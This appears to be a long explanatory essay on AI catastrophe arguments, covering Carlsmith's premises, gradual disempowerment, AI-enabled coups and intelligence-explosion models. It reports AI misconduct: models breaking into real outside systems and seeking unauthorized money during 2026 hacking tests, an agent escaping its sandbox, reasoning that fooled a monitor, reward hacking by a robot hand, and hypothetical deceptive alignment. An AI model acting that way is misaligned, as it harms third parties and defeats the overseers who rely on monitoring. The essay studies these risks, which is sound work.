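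Very little of that difference comes from when the two expect advanced AI. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for the first premise and kept his other numbers, his total would rise only to 6%. The rest comes from how hard they think it is to make AI safe and whether they think people could contain a failure. Soares also doubts that there will be a trillion-dollar accident to learn from, because he expects few systems to be able to do that much damage without also being able to take over. On this view, when Carlsmith's fourth premise holds, the fifth almost always does too, whereas Carlsmith gives that step a 40% chance.

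Soares also objects to the method, which he says commits the "multi-stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion appears. Someone with no firm opinion who gave every step 50% would get 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six, with the same knowledge of AI in both cases.

Another part of the objection is that the premises are correlated. The multiplication allows for this, since each probability assumes the earlier premises are true, but it's hard to make that assumption fully. If companies have deployed dangerous systems, ignored a series of warnings and let those systems do a trillion dollars of damage, then governments are probably not very competent and AI is probably very hard to control. Someone estimating the probability of the fifth premise should imagine a world like that, but may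 instead imagine our own, which has a more reassuring record.

Carlsmith acknowledged these dangers in his original report, so he included the shorter version. It produced the same answer, though he admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also argues that multiplying the probabilities is right when a prediction does require many things to happen, such as that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thinks three steps is about the minimum for an argument of this kind, because a reasonable person could separately doubt that the AI will arrive, that it will be hard to make safe, and that people will fail to cope.

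Soares suggests also writing the argument as a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. By the same arithmetic, a long list would make survival look unlikely. Carlsmith replies that humanity could survive even if some things on such a list went wrong. For example, a mediocre research effort might be enough if the problem turned out to be easy.

Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, since it could happen even if one of the premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. He also has general doubts that favor a lower estimate. The whole story seems to him a very specific way for the future to go, and most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it.

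The charge of a fallacy is a fair warning about how people choose their numbers, but it can't establish that the right answer is 77%. That figure depends on Soares being right that AI is extremely hard to make safe and that failures will be almost impossible to contain, and he would need separate evidence for each claim.

### Mild goals and small errors

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that the danger may be smaller than it looks. She accepts that companies will want AI that pursues goals, but doubts that it will pursue them relentlessly. A perfectly consistent agent would be dangerous with almost any goal, because it would take any opportunity to advance that goal. But real systems can be useful without behaving this way. Grace describes a household robot that runs on a huge collection of reflexes, such as moving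 north when it is in the hallway. It might keep a house tidy for years without ever looking for new ways to do so, including ways that involve controlling the neighborhood.

Grace thinks the market may prefer such systems. Employers often choose people who follow the rules over people who pursue the company's success in ways nobody foresaw. If strongly goal-directed AI tends to cause unpleasant surprises, customers will have a reason to buy less goal-directed systems. She imagines an economy in which AIs try to make Walmart profitable roughly as a human manager would, by forecasting sales and looking for an advantage over competitors.

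Grace's other main argument is that an AI's values might be slightly wrong without being disastrous. People's values already differ, and letting an AI with values within the human range decide would be no worse, on average, than letting some other person decide. She points out that AI has learned to generate realistic human faces without leaving out features such as the nose. If it learns values as well as it has learned faces, the errors may be small.

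Whether an AI would seek power also depends on how far ahead it cares about results. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game building up a fortune. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AIs that do.

These are good reasons to doubt that instrumental convergence applies to every useful AI. They are less convincing for the most ambitious uses. An AI can tidy a house by following familiar routines, but a company that wants a cure no scientist has found needs an AI that can find new methods. Some of those methods may involve getting money or computing power that people would not have approved. A short planning horizon is also less reassuring if an AI could gain a lot of power within a few months.

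The comparison with faces has a similar weakness, because people can't always recognize a bad action the way they can recognize a bad face at a glance. Carlsmith mentions a simulated robot hand that researchers trained by having people rate its attempts to grasp an object. It learned to position the hand so that it only looked to the raters as if it was holding the object. Judged by its ratings, which were usually good, the AI's error was small, but it had not learned to grasp anything. Grace recognizes a more extreme possibility, that training could accidentally produce an AI that understands its situation and fakes good values until it is free to act. She says the real values of such an AI could be almost anything.

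### The break-ins of 2026

Carlsmith and Grace were writing about systems that didn't exist yet. In the summer of 2026, AI companies reported some real cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In all four, the model was instructed to find secret information in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products.

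At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It now says the models showed two kinds of misalignment: recklessness in pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 placed malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When researchers later reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

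The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added hints that it didn't, it attacked much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realized its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise, couldn't find a way to, and then broke into outside systems.

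The incidents are partial evidence for instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed to pay for something to reach its goal, so it tried to get money that nobody had given it. This is the kind of resource acquisition Carlsmith predicts, and the model's only apparent aim was to finish an exercise. But the models' behavior was closer to breaking rules to finish a job than to starting a revolt. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other AIs or tried to hide what they had done. None is known to have resisted shutdown, and two gave up or tried to.

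The finding about concealment needs qualification. Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its internal activity also provided weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure of its claims than it sounded. The finding doesn't cover a separate episode that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, in which it was deliberately given internet access. METR is independently investigating Anthropic's four incidents.

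The incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's third premise. Anthropic puts a lot of effort into safety, yet it built models with a serious flaw, and its tests before release didn't show how serious it was. The company still can't identify a single cause. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. This supports the view that an unsafe system can look attractive to use.

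How strongly it does so depends partly on Carlsmith's distinction between mistakes and misalignment. An AI that loses money because it misjudged a share price has made a mistake, while an AI that steals from its owner is misaligned. A model that honestly took the internet for a simulation would have made a mistake. Anthropic's evidence suggests something in between, with the model's drive to finish the task distorting its judgment of whether it was on the real internet.

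The incidents provide much less support for the fourth premise. They fit its general pattern, since the models misbehaved in a situation that nobody had planned for. But the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, and such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no others as severe. For the fifth premise, seven separate runs by models working alone are almost no evidence of whether AIs could disempower humanity.

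### Can companies train the behavior away?

Carlsmith thought that training might remove most power-seeking without much difficulty, and there is now some evidence for this. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its test agents had escaped from its isolated environment and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos explains in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* (2026). OpenAI then built a test of whether a model that faces a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none.

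Anthropic's newer models also improved, but less completely. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did this only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so it's hard to know what they would do in a real situation. The two companies' tests also differ, so the results don't show that Astra is safer than Claude.

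A fall from 48% to zero in one generation is a good reason to lower the probability of Carlsmith's third premise somewhat. It shows that a company can greatly reduce a dangerous behavior once it knows about it, and it fits his hope that small accidents will lead people to correct their mistakes before large accidents happen. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already seen, and the Anthropic incidents happened in a combination of circumstances that Anthropic's testers had never tried. On a broader set of computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behavior, Astra still scored 2.4%, compared with 22% for Sol, where zero would be perfect.

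Carlsmith's deeper worry is that training against visible power-seeking might leave the tendency in place when nobody is watching. Reading the model's reasoning, as well as counting its actions, would help check for that. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. Astra still has difficulty hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, which would presumably include a takeover.

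## An economy that no longer needs people: the gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if training works and every AI system does what its owner asks. Carlsmith's argument would fail in that case, because no AI would seek power against people's wishes. According to the paper, governments, companies and cultures serve people fairly well mostly because they can't function without people. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, that reason to serve them disappears.

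Like Karnofsky's argument, this one requires AI only about as capable as people. But the AI must also be cheap and plentiful, and eventually able to do physical work, because a government needs human soldiers and police until machines can replace them. AI that matched people only at computer work could start the process but probably couldn't finish it.

### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence institutions without trying to, because institutions depend on human work and thought and so have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more. It is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has depended on people.

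In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money from their own work. If AI did all that work, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what wage earners want.

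Governments have needed people's taxes, labor and military service. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to share power. A government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders, and so can't treat their families too badly.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Customs and ideologies that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. If AIs could spread ideas and act on them, a harmful ideology might survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Transcripts spread online and became training data, and later models from other companies slipped into the same personality after a few lines of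 prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it entertaining.

Earlier machines didn't have these effects because they took over narrow tasks and people moved on to other tasks. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* uses cash machines as an example. Bank tellers had other work when cash machines arrived, but it is hard to see why a bank would keep its staff if the machine could also run the computer systems, advise customers and help set the company's strategy.

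### Why it would be hard to stop

A company that kept people in charge of every important decision would be slower and more expensive than rivals that let AI decide in seconds, and investors would put their money elsewhere. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill that AI will soon have, so there may be fewer capable people even before AI replaces them. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries, especially in military matters.

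In the gradual disempowerment argument, people can lose power without anyone wanting them to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such dangers systemic, meaning that they come from how AI fits into society and don't require any single system to behave badly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that laws may not restrain companies, and voters may not restrain governments, because institutions can also influence each other in ways that work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. Automated companies would have more money to spend on lobbying and a strong reason to oppose limits on automation.

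A remedy for one problem can also create another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people wouldn't need jobs. But the government would no longer need their taxes, while they would depend on it for everything.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a hypothetical government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. It has $10 billion a year to spend either on schools, which would raise wages by 20%, or on power stations, which would raise profits by 20%. The schools would bring in an extra $16 billion in tax and the power stations an extra $4 billion, so a government that cared only about revenue would choose the schools.

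If AI did most of the work, wages might provide $10 billion of the tax and profits $90 billion. The same schools would then bring in $2 billion and the power stations $18 billion. The government might still pay for schools because voters want them, but it would lose money on them. Voters would also have less leverage, because a general strike would cut off about 10% of the government's income, down from at least 80% before.

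Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, countries that already live on oil or similar income. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite, and it needs everyone else's consent less. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to do its work and staff its police, and AI could remove that need too.

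People could lose influence and still live comfortably, perhaps better than today, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Only absolute disempowerment would be likely to kill people on a large scale, but either could be an existential catastrophe.

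### Seizing power with few helpers

In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Coup plotters have always needed many people to obey them. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need, even in established democracies. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies or projects building the most advanced AI.

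They describe three ways AI would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that other people use, and that loyalty might be very hard to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson also distinguishes three routes to a coup. Plotters might turn an existing army against the government, a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last route probably needs the least new equipment, since much of it is surveillance and office work.

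The AI in these scenarios is better than the best human experts at a few skills that matter for seizing power. It doesn't have to do every job, so a coup could come well before most people become economically unnecessary.

Making AI more obedient would reduce the danger that Carlsmith describes but might increase this one, because a perfectly obedient AI soldier would storm the parliament if ordered to. An AI that refused plainly illegal orders from anyone would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide. Outsiders would need a way to check that it would refuse, which is why secret loyalties are such a serious problem.

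### Would people still own the AI, and vote?

Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning companies could make people much richer as AI took over the work, but they doubt it would keep people in charge. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. People can lose influence even as they get richer. For example, if someone's savings grow by 5% a year in an economy growing by 20%, their share of that economy halves about every five years.

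The comparison has a weakness, because the aristocrats lost power to other people. If the law still lets only people own property, humans as a group will own everything, however fast the economy grows. For humanity to lose out, AI systems would have to acquire property of their own, or owners would have to lose real control of what they own. The second is easier to imagine, because small shareholders already have little idea what a large company does from day to day, and they would have even less if AIs ran it too fast for anyone to follow. Many people also own almost nothing, so they would depend on whatever their government chose to pay them.

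Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws meant. Even so, votes may protect people more than the argument implies. Most pensioners neither work nor serve in the army, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and a government that abolished elections would still need those workers to cooperate. No country has tested whether votes alone would protect people if the government needed neither their work nor their military service.

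### What would human work be worth?

Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to expect that people would still have jobs. Suppose an AI running on one chip can do $500 worth of drug research in an hour, or $50 worth of bookkeeping. A person can't do the research but can do $20 worth of bookkeeping in an hour. The AI is better at both, but while chips are scarce, it makes sense to use every chip for research and hire the person to keep the books.

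This works only while chips are scarce. If they became so plentiful that an hour on one cost $1, the AI could do the person's $20 worth of bookkeeping for 40 cents, and nobody would pay the person more than that. Comparative advantage means there will be something useful for people to do, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on, especially if AI businesses also drive up the price of land and energy.

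Chips would probably be scarce at first. A company that reached human-level AI today could run perhaps 10 million to 30 million AI workers, compared with about 5 billion people of working age. If that AI workforce doubled every seven months, in line with the recent growth in computing power, it would take four to five years to match the number of working-age people. Human wages could therefore hold up for some years after AI reached human level, and for longer if AI stayed bad at some essential tasks.

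Wages might rise at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for people. In the model, wages grow early on and then collapse before automation is complete. A long boom in wages would therefore be weak evidence that the danger had passed.

### Could people notice and turn back?

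If AI systems were trustworthy, they could warn people about gradual disempowerment and help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues list a version of this idea as one remedy: AI delegates that would represent a person's interests and keep up with fast, automated institutions. Warnings alone might not achieve much, because an honest adviser could tell a company director both that replacing the staff will be bad for society and that keeping them will bankrupt the company.

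Delegates would be more useful if they could negotiate agreements between competitors and check that everyone kept to them, far more cheaply than human lawyers and diplomats can. This seems promising, since the problem is largely one of competition. But companies would look for ways around limits on AI, because the limits would cost them money. And if only some countries adopted limits, the strongest economies might be the ones whose people had the least power.

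Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one leave out conflict. In them, each change reinforces the next and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, so a trend may slow, split or reverse. There are already signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community.

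Resistance is very likely, as Jedlička says, but its success may depend on timing. Past tyrannies relied on human workers and soldiers, and they eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet people's basic needs. Strikes, protests and police disobedience lose their force as AI replaces the people involved. People would have to act while institutions still needed them, when the economy might be booming.

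It is therefore hard to say how likely the outcome is, and Kulveit and colleagues give no probability. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who personally estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. For this to happen, industry would have to become able to sustain itself without people, and people would have to fail at every stage to stop it. An estimate of 50% seems high without more evidence about the second condition.

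### The job figures of 2026

The first signs that people were becoming unnecessary would presumably appear in the job market. According to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in total, when analysts had expected them to add around 90,000. The labor force also shrank by about 178,000, which helps explain the lower unemployment rate, since the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

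The evidence is less reassuring for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

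Brynjolfsson and his colleagues warn that they can't yet tell how much of this is due to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both findings could be correct, because young people may be finding work in other occupations and many workers aged 22 to 25 aren't recent graduates.

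This evidence can't yet test the gradual disempowerment argument, which is about what happens when AI can do nearly everything more cheaply than people. AI can't do that now, and many firms have been slow to use what it can do. If wages rise before they collapse, both believers and skeptics would expect healthy job figures at this stage. The 19% gap is weak evidence too, because earlier technologies also shut young people out of some occupations without making people in general unnecessary.

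Job figures also measure employment, but the argument is about power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labor's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. The share of government revenue that comes from wages would be another useful measure. If AI were doing most office work cheaply and labor's share were still around 60%, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

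### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should deliberately hand over some of this power. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing would be irrational, just as it would be irrational to keep driving if self-driving cars were much safer.

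Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives rejected the idea of a handover, though without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

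Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He cited earlier essays and interviews in which he defended democratic oversight. But he didn't address his previous remarks about turning decisions over, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). Axios stood by its report.

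Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is reasonable, but it offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, which would happen one task at a time, as AI took over work such as drafting laws, approving loans and choosing suppliers. If AI did nearly all such tasks, people might have very little say over their society without having agreed to let AI govern it. Amodei does allow for slowing or stopping some uses of AI, such as those that threaten severe job losses.

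He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He complained that they talk about human control without doing anything different in their products. All of these companies have a commercial interest in their public image, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time only a week earlier. But the problem he describes is real, since a company can sincerely oppose a handover and still sell the automation that would cause one.

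Some people in the industry seem to regard the outcome as settled. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an AI developer who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different future, but thought this one much better than everyone dying. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude "the silent consensus". He argued against it in a lecture at Harvard, which he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

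A belief like that can help make itself true. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and all withdraw their money. Similarly, a company has little reason to hold back from handing decisions to AI if it thinks its competitors will do so anyway.

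## AI that automates AI research

AI companies have already begun handing AI research over to AI, and automating this work may matter more than automating any other. Many people who worry about AI consider the critical threshold to be human-level performance in AI research, not across the whole economy. An AI that did AI research as well as people could help design a better AI, which would then be even better at AI research. The result might be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI. A company could then go quickly from AI that still fails at much freelance work to superintelligence.

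The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument starts with a superintelligence, but more recent versions start with much less capable AI that only has to be good at AI research.

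"Unquestionably" was too strong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop doesn't have to produce runaway growth. Each improvement might be so much harder to make than the last that progress slows, even though the AIs doing the research keep getting better.

An intelligence explosion would worsen several of the dangers in earlier sections. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it would probably speed up AI progress more than safety research or society's response. Carlsmith hoped people would learn from small accidents, but larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones. A lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability, so rival companies' AIs might no longer keep the leader's in check. A single misaligned AI could also corrupt all of its successors.

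### A simple model of the loop

Several recent models of the loop adapt a 1995 theory of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, and let *C* be the computing power available. The total amount of AI labor is then *C* × *A*. In the version that Ord describes, efficiency improves at this rate:

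growth rate of *A* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as AI improves.

If computing power stays fixed and efficiency doubles, there is twice as much AI labor, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides that rate by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up with every doubling if λ is larger than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and continues at a steady exponential rate if the two are equal.

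For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and λ is 0.7, so that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 62% faster. The table shows what happens next for two values of β.

| Doubling of efficiency | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
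| Total for all ten | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times more efficient. When β is 0.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would take only 7.7 years. On a graph, efficiency would rise toward a vertical asymptote at that date, also called a singularity. The claim is that growth could follow such a curve for a while, until it reaches some limit that the model leaves out. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite.

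When β is 0.9, there is no explosion even though AI does all of the research, so human parity in AI research is not enough by itself to cause one. The outcome also depends on two quantities that are hard to measure, and a moderate change in either can move the model from one column to the other.

### Help from the rest of the economy

Better AI software can also help engineers design better chips, and better chips help people develop software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The whole system could therefore be past the tipping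 point even if software research alone fell short of it.

In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This supports the view that the critical threshold could come long before AI can do most jobs. But the simulation makes the demanding assumption that AI can do all software research. With bottlenecks, the result holds only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

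A similar model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. The tipping point in this model isn't tied to a particular level of AI capability. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can be past the tipping point even when no single company is. A regulator who examined each company separately might therefore miss it.

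### How long each cycle takes

These growth equations treat improvement as continuous, but it happens in steps, because a company must design, train and test a model before using it to design the next one. Ord calls the length of each cycle the "generation time" and shows that it largely determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote.

If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite improvement, so the total improvement by that date is also finite, however large each improvement is. A vertical asymptote therefore requires cycle times to shrink toward zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Cycles lasting 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on would all be over within two years. Cycles lasting 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total length grows without limit, so there would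 be no asymptote.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if computer speeds doubled every two years and AI took over the research behind this progress. After the first doubling, the AI researchers would run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, then six months, then three, and so on. After four years the speed would be infinite.

If no cycle can take less than three months, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, so computers are 32 times faster after four years. After that, they become 16 times faster every year. Ord's result makes a literal singularity much less plausible, but progress could still outpace regulation. At that rate, a government that took two years to pass a law would be regulating machines 256 times faster than those it first discussed.

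Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that directs its work, but this changes only a small part of what makes it capable. Better training methods take months to develop, and a new technology for manufacturing chips can take decades. On one path he finds plausible, growth accelerates as machines replace slower human work, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then levels off. The "singularity within six years" that Davidson and his colleagues describe is therefore probably better understood as a period of very rapid growth than as a date.

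Most of these models also describe growth in the amount of AI labor rather than in its intelligence. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also do research that makes them smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that if labor were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, so the paper's own model separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently it does them. On this view, a company could have millions of AI researchers and still be held back by the few tasks that none of them can do.

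### What AI researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organizations, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason was that it would amplify every other risk. Almost as many worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

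The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on intelligence explosions or through a training program for AI safety researchers. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews also took place before most of the automation described below.

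Some interviewees were concerned about the risk without being confident that it would happen. Interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews, though only two people clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers, and each group had an explanation for the other's views. People at the companies said they had seen rapid progress firsthand, though some also mentioned that firm believers often leave academia to join them. Skeptics pointed out that the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that raising such scenarios could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

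### How much of the research AI already does

AI research involves choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most existing tests cover software engineering and provide little evidence about how well AI chooses ideas. It recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time, how much of the budget goes to computing power, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions.

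Some companies now publish figures of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, collects the main ones. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. OpenAI's researchers use 5.7 workdays of AI labor for each workday of their own.

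The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of research progress, because it can write far more without discovering anything. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research work that AI leads is more informative. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve it. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic says that no part of the research it measures is fully autonomous.

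The slowest remaining steps limit the overall gain, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If people still do 10% of the work at their old speed, making the other 90% instantaneous speeds up the whole process only tenfold. Anthropic reports that about 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate the remaining human steps, because each one they remove brings a larger gain than the last.

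So far the measured acceleration is much smaller than one might expect from the figures for code. METR examined Anthropic's progress in October and found that its models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that Anthropic's internal AI systems were probably contributing. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment to date, but most of the decisive evidence in it was redacted. It also measures the kind of task that AI learns most easily. Still, a doubling is large enough to suggest that AI's contribution to AI research has started to matter.

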